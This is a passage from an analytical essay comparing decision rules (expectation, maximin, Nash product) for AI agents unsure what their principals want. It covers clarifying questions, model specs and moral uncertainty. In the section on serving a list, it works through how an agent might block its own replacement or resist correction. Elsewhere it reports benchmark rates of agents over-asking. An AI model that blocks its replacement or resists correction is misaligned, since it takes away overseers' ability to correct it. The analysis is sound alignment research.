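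A less rigid version of R4 would give the assistant credit for discovering that the manager had meant a different folder, and both cautious rules might then allow the assistant to ask. Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent avoids the problem with a separate rule that hands control to a mentor when the agent's worst-case value is zero.

One yes-or-no question can be nearly as good as a full answer. Asking "Do you mainly want outdated files removed?" raises the expected score to 7.8, because the assistant chooses Delete after a yes and Archive after a no. Asking "Is this for an audit?" raises it only to 6.7.

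The amount of information a question yields is an unreliable guide to its value. Suppose R1 has two equally likely versions that give every plan the same score. A question that tells them apart yields 0.6 bits on average, more than the 0.47 bits from the audit question, but it can't change the assistant's choice. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) proposes valuing a question by how far the exchange moves a model's probability towards the true goal, so it could assign value to this question. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) instead measures how much more likely the user's reply makes the correct final answer. That seems closer to what matters, although it doesn't measure how bad a wrong answer would be.

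### Asking about a reward function

The robot in inverse reward design avoids pots of gold as well as lava, and its designers expected follow-up questions to be the main remedy. In later versions of the method, the robot shows a person several candidate reward functions and asks which would produce the best behaviour in a given environment. It then updates its credences and looks for the next question it expects to be most informative.

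Suppose a robot has equal credence in lava weights of −10, 0 and 10, and asks a person whether to cross one lava square or take a detour that loses 1 point. Assume the person chooses each route with a probability proportional to the exponential of its true score. If the person chooses the detour, the robot's credence in −10 rises from 33% to 79% and its average lava weight falls from 0 to −7.9. Under the expectation rule, the robot treated lava as harmless ground before the question, but now it takes the detour.

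If the person prefers to cross, the average rises to about 5.8 and the credence in −10 falls below one in 10,000. But strict maximin still takes the detour, because −10 is still a candidate. A maximin robot can learn from such an answer only if it drops readings that have become very improbable. The environment in the question also has to contain lava, or all the candidates will lead to the same behaviour and the answer won't help distinguish them.

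*Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) describes an assistant booking a flight for Alice, who has asked for the shortest flight but usually chooses cheap ones.

| Flight | Cost in dollars | Hours | Best choice if an hour is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 9 | less than 0.25 dollars |
| 2 | 2 | 5 | 0.25 to 1.33 dollars |
| 3 | 6 | 2 | 1.33 to 3 dollars |
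| 4 | 9 | 1 | more than 3 dollars |

In the paper's example, Alice's request implies that an hour is worth $9 to her, while her past choices imply that it is worth about $0.11. An assistant that lists only these two readings would ask whether she wants the fastest flight or the cheapest. It could never learn that she would pay $2 to save an hour and so prefers Flight 3. Krasheninnikov and colleagues therefore want the assistant to give some credence to every trade-off in between, and to ask Alice before booking.

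Multiplying the evidence from the two sources, as Bayes' rule normally requires, works badly here because each source makes the other's conclusion look almost impossible. At least one of them must therefore rest on a mistaken model of Alice. Where the sources agree, the assistant can ask one fewer question, but it will miss any mistake they share.

But an agent can't settle every doubt before it starts. Krasheninnikov and colleagues point out that nobody wants a household robot that has to learn how they like their walls painted before it will bake a cake. They adapt the penalty from attainable utility preservation so that it counts only losses of ability, and they apply it when the agent chooses its next action rather than when it evaluates whole plans. The agent can then begin an ambitious plan and pause just before a step that would close off an option. For example, the assistant could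 sort all the drafts into a subfolder and ask the manager only before emptying it.

### Serving a list or learning from it

One commenter on the maximin design worried about an agent whose list of possible readings includes a mistaken one. If the agent predicts that people will notice the mistake and build a successor without that reading, it has a reason to stop them, or to make the successor serve that reading too.

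The designer replied that the default already includes people building the successor, so blocking the successor counts as a loss, but only if the successor's goal is on the list. Suppose the list includes both that goal and the mistaken reading, and the default scores zero under both.

| Plan | Intended reading | Mistaken reading |
|---|---|---|
| Allow the replacement | 0 | 0 |
| Block it and carry on | −5 | 5 |
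| Block it and do the successor's job better | 1 | 5 |

Maximin rejects the second plan because of the loss under the intended reading, so the reply answers the simplest version of the worry. But maximin doesn't rule out the third plan. The default protects the intended reading's score but not people's ability to replace the agent, so an agent that expects to do better than its successor will block the replacement.

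The other rules can lead to the same resistance if the agent treats the list as its goal rather than as a set of guesses. An assistant that is 60% sure of R1 and one with a fixed instruction to give R1 a weight of 0.6 act alike until the manager answers. If the answer is R3, the first assistant switches to Label. The second still rates Delete at 6.5 and Label at 4.0, and it would give up to 2.5 points to avoid the correction.

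Learning doesn't remove the danger completely. An assistant that has become certain of R1 sees no value in further questions and expects to lose 6 points if someone makes it choose Label. It will accept correction only while it thinks the person correcting it may know something it doesn't.

### Abandoning a plan after the evidence arrives

Changing course after new evidence is often sensible. For example, if the manager rules out an audit, a maximin assistant switches from Label to Archive, and it could have planned to do so. But maximin and the Nash product rule can also lead an agent to plan what it will do if it sees certain evidence, then abandon the plan when it sees that evidence.

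In the example with outcomes A, B and C, the best plan under maximin is to follow the signal. Suppose the signal points to the first reading and the agent then applies maximin again. Both readings are still possible, so the agent compares A's lowest score, 0, with C's, 3, and chooses C. It would also choose C after the other signal, so its guarantee is 3, not the 3.75 it had planned for.

The Nash product rule reverses its plan too. With equal credences and a default of zero, the best plan in advance is again to follow the signal, for 3.75 under each reading. After a signal for the first reading, the credences are 75% and 25%. The agent can now choose A with probability $x$ and C otherwise, for a product of

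$$(3+2x)^{0.75}\,(3-3x)^{0.25},$$

which is highest at $x = 0.375$. So the agent chooses A only 37.5% of the time, although the plan was to choose it every time. If it does this after either signal, its expected score is about 3.28 under both readings. Recalculating has made it worse off whichever reading is right.

The expectation rule keeps to the plan. At 75% credence, A averages 3.75 and C averages 3, so A is still the better choice.

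The reversals happen because a high score in one branch of a plan can make up for a low score in another. Once the agent knows which branch it is in, the other branch's score no longer counts under the cautious rules. The agent can avoid reversals by committing to its original policy, but it must then choose A after the first signal even though C ranks higher when maximin is applied afresh. It also can't commit to responses it didn't think of in advance.

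An agent that can't commit will also undervalue questions. If asking for the signal lowers the payoff by 0.5 points, a committed maximin agent still asks, because 3.25 is more than 3. An agent that expects to choose C anyway would get 2.5 after asking, so it does better not to ask.

### Guidance for language models

OpenAI and Anthropic publish documents describing how their models should behave. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) covers unclear requests in some detail, and different parts resemble different rules.

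- The model should assume that a user wants roughly what an average, reasonable person would want, and should avoid trivial questions. This is close to acting on the most likely reading.
- If the intent is unclear, the model should give a robust answer or a safe guess where it can, state its assumptions, and ask when appropriate.
- When the model acts as an agent, it should minimise the *expected irreversible* costs of a misunderstanding. This is the expectation rule, but it counts only one kind of loss.
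- If doubts about side effects remain, the model should make reasonable assumptions that would be acceptable in any plausible scenario. This resembles a worst case over credible readings, but a plan only has to be acceptable, not the one with the highest minimum.

In one example, a user asks the model to unsubscribe from unread newsletters and delete old promotional emails. In the recommended reply, the model offers to show the user a list before unsubscribing, and to archive the promotional emails instead of deleting them. This is much like choosing Archive for the folder and checking with the manager first.

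Questions also have drawbacks, according to the guidance, because users who have to confirm every trivial step may start approving everything without reading it. For longer tasks, OpenAI therefore wants the user and the model to agree in advance on what the model may do, what side effects are acceptable and when it must stop to ask. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the advice on side effects as considerations to balance rather than a single mechanical rule.

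The current version of OpenAI's Model Spec dates from 29 October 2026. The announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, puts faithfulness to human intent first among five values. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares the new text with the old. When a question is ambiguous, the model should cover all the possible meanings if it can. It should check with users who might not endorse their own request on reflection, and it may offer a safer alternative. But it should not treat its prediction of what someone would eventually decide as a decision they have already made.

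A written answer can cover two interpretations in two paragraphs, but an action usually can't cover both, because the assistant can't both delete a draft and keep it. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), the model should state its assumption or ask for high-stakes actions and when the context is unclear or sensitive. An agent that pays bills automatically, for example, should check with the user if a payee's bank details have changed.

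OpenAI has also weakened one safeguard. Mowshowitz notes that the section on controlling side effects used to be a rule that nobody could override, and is now a default that users can explicitly change. However, a new section requires the model to support oversight, correction and shutdown. This requirement doesn't depend on how the model weighs readings, so it addresses the problem of resistance more directly than a well-chosen default does. But it describes intended behaviour, and Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI admits its models do not yet fully follow the document.

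Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) generally prefers good values and judgement to strict rules and decision procedures, so it doesn't adopt expectation, maximin, the Nash product or any other formula as a general method. It accepts that clear rules make sense when errors would be severe enough to make predictability critical, which is roughly the argument for using a worst-case rule only when the stakes are high. When Claude's priorities conflict, Anthropic generally puts not undermining human oversight ahead of being helpful. As in OpenAI's document, accepting correction is a separate requirement, so the model doesn't have to derive it from its uncertainty about what people want.

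### Whether agents ask or guess

Li and colleagues report that language models without special training tend to settle on one interpretation of an incomplete question and give a confident wrong answer. Prompting alone didn't fix this in their experiments, because the models then either asked for clarification on every question or asked too vaguely to get the missing information. Their training method therefore gives separate rewards for knowing when to ask and for asking something useful.

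*LHAW* (2026) tests agents on long tasks from which the researchers have removed details. The agents can ask a simulated user questions, and the user can reveal anything in the original instructions. Another language model checks the questions for faults. GPT-5.2 asked for too much clarification in 38% of the trials in which it asked anything, while Gemini models asked for too little in 31%. Across all models, the share with too little clarification was 26% overall and 48% among failed tasks. Poor questions may have caused some of those failures, but harder tasks could also lead to both poor questions and failure. Even with a user ready to help, the agents performed worse than they did with full instructions.

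Training can improve the decision to ask. *CLEAT* (2026) describes an agent that asked a question on 85.6% of vague instructions, the highest rate among the methods compared. Across vague and clear instructions together, it decided correctly whether to ask 83.95% of the time. The second figure is the better test, since an agent that always asked would score 100% on the first. But both figures count all vague instructions equally. In the folder example, the value of asking depends on how much the manager could lose from a wrong guess, but an agent could score well while asking about file names and guessing about deletions.

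Fewer questions can be just as useful if the agent chooses them well. In *Asking What Matters* (2026), an agent questions a simulated user once before starting on an incomplete software task. A model trained to ask questions that matter to the task and that users can answer matched GPT-5's performance of 36.8%, with an average of 3.0 questions instead of 5.1. The user's ability to answer matters here too, because the 1.4-point figure for asking the manager assumes a reliable answer, and a manager who has never thought about audits may not be able to give one.

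An agent can also state its assumption and carry on. Counting only the agent's questions would leave these cases out, so *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) sorts research agents' responses by whether the agent asks, states an assumption, or shows no sign of having noticed the gap. A stated assumption is often enough for a research report, because the user can read it and ask for changes. In the shared folder case, stating the assumption helps only if the manager sees it before the assistant deletes anything.

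The software around a model also affects how well it handles unclear tasks. *AM-Bench* (2026) tests combinations of models and harnesses (the programs that give a model its context and run its tools) on tasks with missing or ambiguous information. The same change to a harness can raise one model's success rate and lower another's, so a company that changes its model or harness should test again whether its agent asks before it acts.

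## Is there a principled case for one rule over the others?

An agent that has asked every useful question may still have several readings of its goal left. Examples alone aren't enough to choose a rule for handling them, because each rule looks sensible in some examples and foolish in others. Decision theorists have looked for general conditions that any good rule should meet. Two of these, independence and unanimity, together rule out everything except weighted sums of the readings' scores, so anyone who defends maximin or the Nash product has to explain which condition to give up.

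### Independence and unanimity

Under the independence axiom, if plan A is at least as good as plan B, then a lottery that gives A with probability $p$, and otherwise some third plan C, must be at least as good as the same lottery with B in place of A. C is equally likely in both lotteries, so it shouldn't affect the comparison.

The Nash product rule breaks this axiom in the folder example, where it ranks Archive above Delete by 5.81 to 4.27. Suppose the office sends nine folders in ten, chosen at random, to a colleague who always carries out Label. The assistant must decide in advance what to do if it gets this folder. The table shows the expected gains before anyone knows where the folder will go.

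| Assistant's plan | R1 | R2 | R3 | Average | Nash product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | 4.6 | 3.7 | 3.8 | 4.25 | 4.23 |
| Archive | 4.3 | 4.1 | 3.9 | 4.20 | 4.20 |

The Nash rule now ranks Delete first, because the likely 4 points from Label make Delete's low scores under R2 and R3 matter less. If the folder then arrives and the assistant applies the rule again, it chooses Archive. The expectation rule ranks Delete first both times.

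Maximin also violates independence. It scores the plans $(5, 0)$ and $(0, 5)$ at 0 each, so independence requires a coin toss between them to be equally good. But the toss has an expected score of 2.5 on each reading, so maximin scores it 2.5.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent whose preferences satisfy independence, along with a few less disputed conditions, acts as if it maximised the average of some score. Their theorem doesn't say how that score depends on the readings. A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi does. As Diffractor, in *Unifying Bargaining Notions (2/2)*, summarises it, the theorem concerns an overall score $U$ that never contradicts a unanimous verdict: if $x$ is at least as good as $y$ on every individual score $U_i$, then $U(x) \ge U(y)$. Such a score must have the form

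$$U = b + \sum_i a_i U_i,$$

where no $a_i$ is negative.

If two plans have the same score under every reading, unanimity applied in both directions means $U$ must be equal for both, so $U$ can depend only on the list of the readings' scores. A coin toss between two plans has a score under each reading halfway between the two plans' scores, and its $U$ is likewise halfway between theirs. The same averaging holds for every lottery, with weights set by the odds, so $U$ is a linear function of the scores.

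Harsanyi's theorem does not require a reading with 60% credence to get a weight of 0.6, or determine which reading's points to use as the unit. It also assumes that everyone agrees about the facts. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) derives Harsanyi's weighted sum as the special case in which beliefs match. An assistant with one set of beliefs meets that condition, but it still has to find a common unit.

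### Would the readings agree in advance?

Stuart Armstrong's *When Goodharting is optimal* defends averaging in a different way. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good guide once someone optimises for it. In the post's example, a robot starts in the middle of three squares. On one reading of its goal, it earns a point for every turn it spends in the left square, and on the other, for every turn in the right square. If the left reading is slightly more probable, a robot following the expectation rule goes left and stays there.

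Advocates for the two readings would both agree to let the robot back only the more probable one, provided they didn't yet know which that was and each had an even chance. In ten turns, the robot can collect 10 points by staying on one side, so each advocate can expect 5 points from this policy. If the robot switches sides halfway through, it wastes a turn and the readings get 5 and 4 points, an average of 4.5. If it keeps moving back and forth, the average is 2.5. Backing one reading still seems unfair to the other, but the losing advocate would object only after learning which reading was more probable.

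Armstrong acknowledges that a policy of backing the less likely reading, or one chosen at random, would be just as acceptable under each reading. The readings therefore give the actor a reason to go to one side and stay there, but not a reason to choose that side using the credences. The actor uses the credences because it wants to serve the intended goal. If they are accurate at 51% and 49%, going left earns 5.1 points on average under the intended reading, and going right earns 4.9.

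The post lists conditions under which we shouldn't be unduly afraid of this kind of single-mindedness:

- The machine averages over all the readings instead of maximising the likeliest one. The two policies coincide for the robot only because any turn that serves one reading is lost to the other.
- The intended reading is on the list, and nothing systematically lowers its credence.
- The scores are normalised.
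- If the intended goal has diminishing returns, the readings include them.

Armstrong thinks the second condition is the hardest to guarantee. People's goals are usually complicated, and a learning system that prefers simple explanations will give a complicated goal less credence than a crude substitute. In the folder example, "delete old files" is a simpler account of the manager's request than "delete old files unless an auditor might need them".

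Diminishing returns explain much of our unease about extreme plans. A world with twice as much friendship and no fun isn't as good as one with both, but under a reading that adds the two linearly, the extra friendship makes up for the lost fun. If the robot's rewards shrink even slightly with repetition, its best policy in an endless task is to keep visiting both sides. A commenter objected that it may be hard to learn how fast returns diminish, and that readings with the slowest rate could dominate an average over several rates. Armstrong proposed normalising those readings as well.

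*Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* (2019), a reply to Armstrong's earlier posts, questions whether averaging solves the problem. If a slightly wrong goal is dangerous to optimise, a blend of slightly wrong goals may be too. Credences set the rate at which the machine trades one reading against another, but they don't guarantee any reading a share of the result. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and the intended reading has 40% credence. A plan that scores 0 under it and 1 under all the others averages 0.6, while a plan that serves only the intended reading averages 0.4. Unless some compromise averages more than 0.6, the intended reading gets nothing. Only a credence above one half rules this out in general.

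Armstrong replied in the comments that this holds only if the intended goal is roughly linear. If its value falls steeply when something essential is lost, and the machine's estimates reflect this, acting on the average will protect it. The two agreed that such information helps, but not on whether it could ever be complete.

### Turning a minimum into a better average

In *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart* (2021), Armstrong argues more generally against maximin. Anyone who takes a minimum over possible goals should have a reason to expect it to work, and that reason is information about the goals. If averaging would cause a problem, the designer can ask how bad it is and how much it would be worth giving up to avoid it, then include the answers in the average.

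The post's example is a machine that knows every quantity that might matter but not exactly which ones do. Some may be valuable in proportion to their amount. Others may be necessary, such as the existence of conscious minds, so that nothing else has value without them. A third kind, such as suffering, may be disastrous at very low values. Each guess $\sigma$ about which quantities really matter gives a score

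$$U_\sigma = \Bigl(\sum v\Bigr)\prod H(w) - \sum e^{-z},$$

where $v$, $w$ and $z$ run over the valuable, necessary and potentially disastrous quantities in that guess. $H(w)$ is 0 if $w$ is negative and 1 otherwise, so one missing necessity wipes out the whole first term.

Suppose the list of possibly necessary quantities has a trillion trillion entries, of which only one is necessary. If one entry goes negative, the average loses a trillion-trillionth of its first term. The minimum loses the whole term, because under one of the guesses that entry is the necessary one. A maximin machine therefore protects every entry, however much of the valuable quantities it must sacrifice.

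Maximin can also stop protecting files that might be needed. Suppose the folder holds a thousand old files, the auditor needs exactly one, and the assistant can't tell which. Deleting one file has a 0.1% chance of losing the record. On the worst reading, that file was the one the auditor needed, so maximin gives no further reason to keep the other 999, while the average still does. Armstrong describes a related failure, in which one possibly necessary quantity is already negative. The maximin machine would then give up nearly everything valuable for a tiny chance of restoring it.

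Armstrong admits that the comparison is not quite fair, because it sets a carefully built average against a crude minimum over the same functions. A designer could choose better functions for the minimum, but that requires the same knowledge of trade-offs as building a good average. For the third kind of quantity, the two rules behave alike up to a constant factor, since the exponential makes a severe loss dominate under both. Armstrong also concedes that a minimum might be safer in practice if people are bad at writing down what they know about their own preferences, and he calls the general argument "not fully proven".

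### Choice without a single set of credences

Armstrong's method requires the actor to assign a probability to each problem, but *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-unique Prior* (Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler, 1989) describes a rational agent who can't do this.

A well-known example by Daniel Ellsberg shows why someone might want such a theory. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". The first preference suggests that they expect fewer than 30 black balls, and the second that they expect more than 30. No single set of credences fits both preferences, but a dislike of unknown odds could explain them.

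Gilboa and Schmeidler keep the ordinary requirements that the agent can rank all plans without cycles or sudden jumps, and that it never prefers a plan that is worse in every state. They then make two changes, given here with readings in place of states:

- Certainty independence: mixing two plans with a third must not change their order if the third scores the same under every reading. Full independence would require this for *any* third plan.
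- Uncertainty aversion: if two plans are equally good, a coin toss between them is at least as good as either.

They prove that an agent meeting these conditions acts as if it had a set $C$ of possible credences and ranked plans by

$$\min_{q \in C}\ \sum_i q_i\, g_i(a).$$

This is the expectation rule if $C$ contains a single set of credences, and maximin over the readings if $C$ contains every possible set. Both rules satisfy the axioms, as does everything in between, so the axioms show that maximin is coherent but not that anyone should be that cautious. An assistant that puts its credence in R1 between 40% and 70%, and considers R2 three times as likely as R3, would choose Archive. Archive's lowest average over that range is 5.5, compared with 4.75 for Delete and 4 for Label.

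The Nash product doesn't even satisfy certainty independence. Label scores 4 under every reading, yet mixing Archive and Delete with it reversed the order of those two options. A defender could fairly answer that "the same score under every reading" means nothing if the readings have no common unit, but the rule still breaks full independence, which doesn't need one.

### When something picks the worst case

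The best reply to Armstrong comes from a commenter on the 2021 post, who imagines driving a vehicle across a minefield. An opponent has a limited number of mines and has placed them to maximise the chance of hitting the vehicle. If the driver can predict where the mines are, or how likely each position is, averaging works. Otherwise the driver has to work out what a clever opponent would do, which means looking for the worst distribution of mines.

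Suppose an opponent places a mine on one of two roads, and the mine explodes half the time when a vehicle drives over it. If the opponent can predict which road the driver will take, the driver faces a 50% chance of an explosion, but tossing a coin to choose the road reduces this to 25%, wherever the mine is. If the driver considers the two positions equally likely, the expectation rule rates both roads and the coin toss the same, so it doesn't tell the driver to be unpredictable.

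Armstrong's view can partly accommodate this. In such a game, the maximin choice is also one of the best choices under the credences that match the opponent's best strategy. But the driver has to solve the worst-case problem to find those credences, so averaging over them only restates the maximin result. The manager is not an opponent, though. In the folder table, the least favourable credences put all the probability on R3, which the assistant considers only 10% likely.

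A search for high scores can make misreadings behave like mines even if nobody placed them. Suppose a thousand plans are all worth zero, and their scores contain independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The plan with the highest score will look about 3.2 points better than it is. With a million plans, the figure is about 4.9. A stronger optimiser therefore selects plans with bigger errors, even though the scoring is no less accurate.

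An actor that knows how large the errors are can correct for this and still use averages. If the plans' true values vary as much as the errors do, it should halve each score's distance from the mean, and shrink scores further for plans that are harder to judge. This is Armstrong's recipe again, and it fails for plans so unusual that nobody knows how wrong their scores might be. *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* argues that a strong search will end up among those plans. Readings learned from the same evidence give similar scores to familiar plans but different scores to strange ones. There are far more strange plans, so the search may find one that most readings rate extremely highly, and their scores may outweigh that of a plausible reading that rates it terribly.

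Maximin would reject that plan, but only because one of the listed readings gives it a low score. If all the readings share the error, taking the minimum offers no protection. The manager's meaning also doesn't change in response to the assistant's plan, as the placement of an opponent's mines might. A strong search is therefore a reason to distrust very high scores on unusual plans, but not to assume the worst about everything. The 2019 essay adds that a search over a rich enough set of hypotheses could create a real adversary by producing a process with its own goals.

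Another response is to search less hard for the best plan. The essay favours quantilization, in which an agent picks at random from, say, the highest-scoring 1% of the plans it might ordinarily choose. If one ordinary plan in a million is disastrous, this raises the chance of disaster to at most one in 10,000, however wrong the scores are. The agent can safely use a smaller fraction when it is surer of its goal.

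### Proportional influence and geometric rationality

If the agent can randomise, the Nash product guarantees each reading a share of its best permitted gain at least equal to its credence, so a reading with 40% credence gets at least 40% of that gain. The expectation rule gives no such guarantee. In the comments on *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, the essay's author mentions the weighted product because it would never be worth reducing one reading's value to zero for the sake of the others, but expects the product to have problems of its own.

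Scott Garrabrant's posts on geometric rationality develop the Nash product rule into a general view of choice. A geometrically rational agent averages utility within each reading, then multiplies the averages across readings. Garrabrant presents this as a way to have both efficiency and fairness when nobody knows the right units for comparing utility between readings.

One argument starts by rescaling each reading so that the plan the Nash product selects gains exactly 1. In the folder example, that plan is Archive, so the gains under R1, R2 and R3 are divided by Archive's gains of 7, 5 and 3, respectively.

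| Plan | R1 | R2 | R3 | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | 1.43 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 0.98 | 0.20 |
| Archive | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Label | 0.57 | 0.80 | 1.33 | 0.72 | 0.57 |

In these units, all three rules choose Archive. The same rescaling makes the rules agree whenever the actor can randomise and some plan gains under every reading. The Nash choice then scores 1 under every reading, and no other plan averages above 1. A plan's lowest score can't exceed its average, so no plan has a lowest score above 1 either.

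The agreement is elegant, but it depends on units derived from the Nash solution itself. A different set of available plans could produce different units, and someone who already knows that a failed audit would take up twenty hours of the manager's time has no reason to use those units instead of hours. The compromise is also uneven. *The Nash solution is more utilitarian than egalitarian* proves formal versions of the claim that Nash's solution lies between maximising the total and equalising the gains, but closer to maximising the total.

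Garrabrant accepts that the Nash product breaks independence, and defends this with the example of a couple, Alice and Bob, choosing where to live. Alice prefers Atlanta and Bob prefers Boston. Suppose Atlanta scores 5 for Alice and 2 for Bob, and Boston scores 2 for Alice and 6 for Bob. With equal weights, the products are 10 for Atlanta and 12 for Boston, so they choose Boston.

Then Bob learns of a possible job in California, which would score 2 for Alice and 10 for Bob and has an 80% chance of coming through. If their fallback is Boston, their expected scores are 2 and 9.2, for a product of 18.4. If it is Atlanta, the scores are 2.6 and 8.4, for a product of 21.84. So the couple now plans to move to Atlanta if the job falls through. Bob had a good chance of getting most of what he wanted, so it seems fair that Alice should get her way otherwise.

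The usual objection is that someone could exploit them. When the job falls through, a trader could offer to move them to Boston for a small fee, and they would accept if they compared the two cities again. Garrabrant replies that they wouldn't accept, because they still count the California branch even though it didn't happen. An agent that keeps to the policy it would have chosen at the start can't be exploited this way, but its choices then depend on possibilities it knows are no longer possible.

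That is easier to accept for a couple than for an assistant. Bob had a real chance at the job, and Alice benefits from Atlanta. But if the manager wanted outdated files removed, a good result that the audit reading would have had in another branch doesn't compensate anyone.

### A coin flip in place of a compromise

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt don't object to the Nash product's violation of independence in itself, since they expect any real alternative to the expectation rule to violate some axiom of expected utility. They object that, when value rises linearly with spending, the Nash product ranks splitting a donation 60/40 equal to tossing a weighted coin to decide where the whole donation goes, though people who want to split probably don't want the coin toss.

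One defence is that if a million donors with the same credences each toss the weighted coin, their combined money is split about 60/40. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt reply that this brings in the separate problem of how donors should coordinate, before settling what one uncertain person should do. Lloyd, in *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*, isn't sure that treating the split and the coin alike is a mistake.

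The Nash product ranks an even split above a fair coin toss between gains of $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ if the actor multiplies the gains within each outcome before averaging over chance, as in the version that Fan and colleagues study. The coin toss then scores zero, because one of the gains is zero in each outcome.

This version also satisfies independence, because it maximises the average of a single score attached to each outcome. By Harsanyi's theorem, it must therefore violate unanimity. For example, it ranks a certain outcome of $(0.01, 0.01)$ above the coin toss, which scores zero, even though the coin toss has an expected gain of 0.5 under each theory, fifty times as much. This version is also much harder to compute.

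Giving up unanimity means sometimes rejecting an option that every reading of a single request favours, and so accepting a worse expected result whichever reading is right. If the actor dislikes gambling on the manager's behalf, it can include that dislike in each reading's scores. It then has no reason to reject a lottery that every reading still favours.

### The verdict and the replies

In their 2019 draft, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively conclude that the Nash rule is inferior to at least one version of the expectation rule. Their main reasons are the coin flip and the rule's sensitivity to how someone divides up a decision. They think the best case against this conclusion is that the Nash rule resists fanaticism better. The version they published in 2024 is more balanced. As Kaczmarek and colleagues quote it, bargaining is "not obviously superior" to maximising expected value,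 but "neither is it clearly inferior".

Michael Plant, in the Happier Lives Institute's *Wheeling and dealing* (2022), tentatively prefers bargaining to the expectation rule. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant later worked out a version called the moral marketplace. Each theory starts with a share of the person's resources equal to the person's credence in it, and theories trade only if both gain. The default is therefore the outcome when each share is spent as its theory recommends, and Nash's formula, with equal exponents, selects the trade.

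In one example, Jane divides her credence equally between a theory that favours more births and one that opposes them. A fertility charity scores 10 under the first theory and −10 under the second, a contraception charity scores −10 and 10, and malaria nets score 3 under both. If half the money goes to each theory's preferred charity, the effects cancel and the result scores zero under both. Spending everything on nets is better under both theories, so a bargain between them selects nets. The expectation rule also selects nets, unless Jane gives one theory more than 65% credence.

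The two approaches disagree about a flooded mine in which 10 giraffes are trapped in one shaft and 20 canaries in another. One theory counts all the animals equally, and the other counts a canary as a quarter of a giraffe.

| Action | Equal status | Unequal status | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save the giraffes | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Save the canaries | 20 | 5 | 12.5 |
| Block neither shaft, so that some of each survive | 16 | 8 | 12 |

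This choice can't be split like money, so the marketplace gives each theory a chance of deciding it instead. With equal credences, a coin toss between the theories' preferred options has an expected score of 15 on one theory and 7.5 on the other. Blocking neither shaft scores higher on both, and the marketplace selects that option. If the units in the table are comparable, the expectation rule favours saving the canaries.

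When the theories have nothing to trade, the choice is left to the lottery. Someone with 10% credence in a theory that favours pushing a man in front of a trolley to save two others would have a 10% chance of pushing him. One of the three authors finds this plausible and another finds it "wildly unattractive". Their alternative is to take whichever option the lottery would most probably select. This removes the randomness, but with credences of 51% and 49% and no possible trade, it follows the more likely theory regardless of the stakes.

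Where money is divisible, the marketplace gives a definite answer to the coin-flip objection, since a donor whose theories can't agree on a trade splits the donation. But the marketplace chooses the split because it is the default. If value rises linearly with the amount given, the weighted coin is equally good according to each theory. Lloyd points out that the earlier Nash rules no longer give the proportional split when value isn't linear. For example, if the value of global health spending rises with the square root of the amount, a donor with 60% credence in that cause would give it only about 43% under the default that combines each theory's worst score, and about 50% under the lottery default.

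Ownership also has a drawback. Kaczmarek and colleagues describe George, who could spend his savings on a dream car or on malaria nets. The theory he mostly believes permits either, while a demanding theory requires him to buy the nets. Spending everything on nets is better under the demanding theory and acceptable under the permissive one, but the marketplace lets George spend the permissive theory's share on the car. They consider this a welcome freedom from an overly demanding morality. An assistant has no use for this freedom. If it skips an action that would help under one reading of the manager's request and do no harm under the others, it wastes a chance to help.

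The case for bargaining also assumes that moral uncertainty differs from uncertainty about facts. Kaczmarek and colleagues argue that rival moral theories may share no scale of value, and that a good compromise between them is more attractive than a good gamble. What a manager meant by "tidy the shared folder" is much closer to an ordinary fact. The manager could often settle it in a sentence, and could say how many hours each mistake would waste.

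Lloyd notes that people also split their money when they are unsure about ordinary facts, often for poor reasons. Savers offered four bond funds and one stock fund tend to put four-fifths of their money into bonds, but with four stock funds and one bond fund they tend to put four-fifths into stocks. Lloyd trusts the intuition in favour of splitting between moral theories because it survives reflection better than this habit does. An assistant that is unsure what its manager meant is more like the savers, so the wish to give every reading a share is weaker evidence for splitting in its case.
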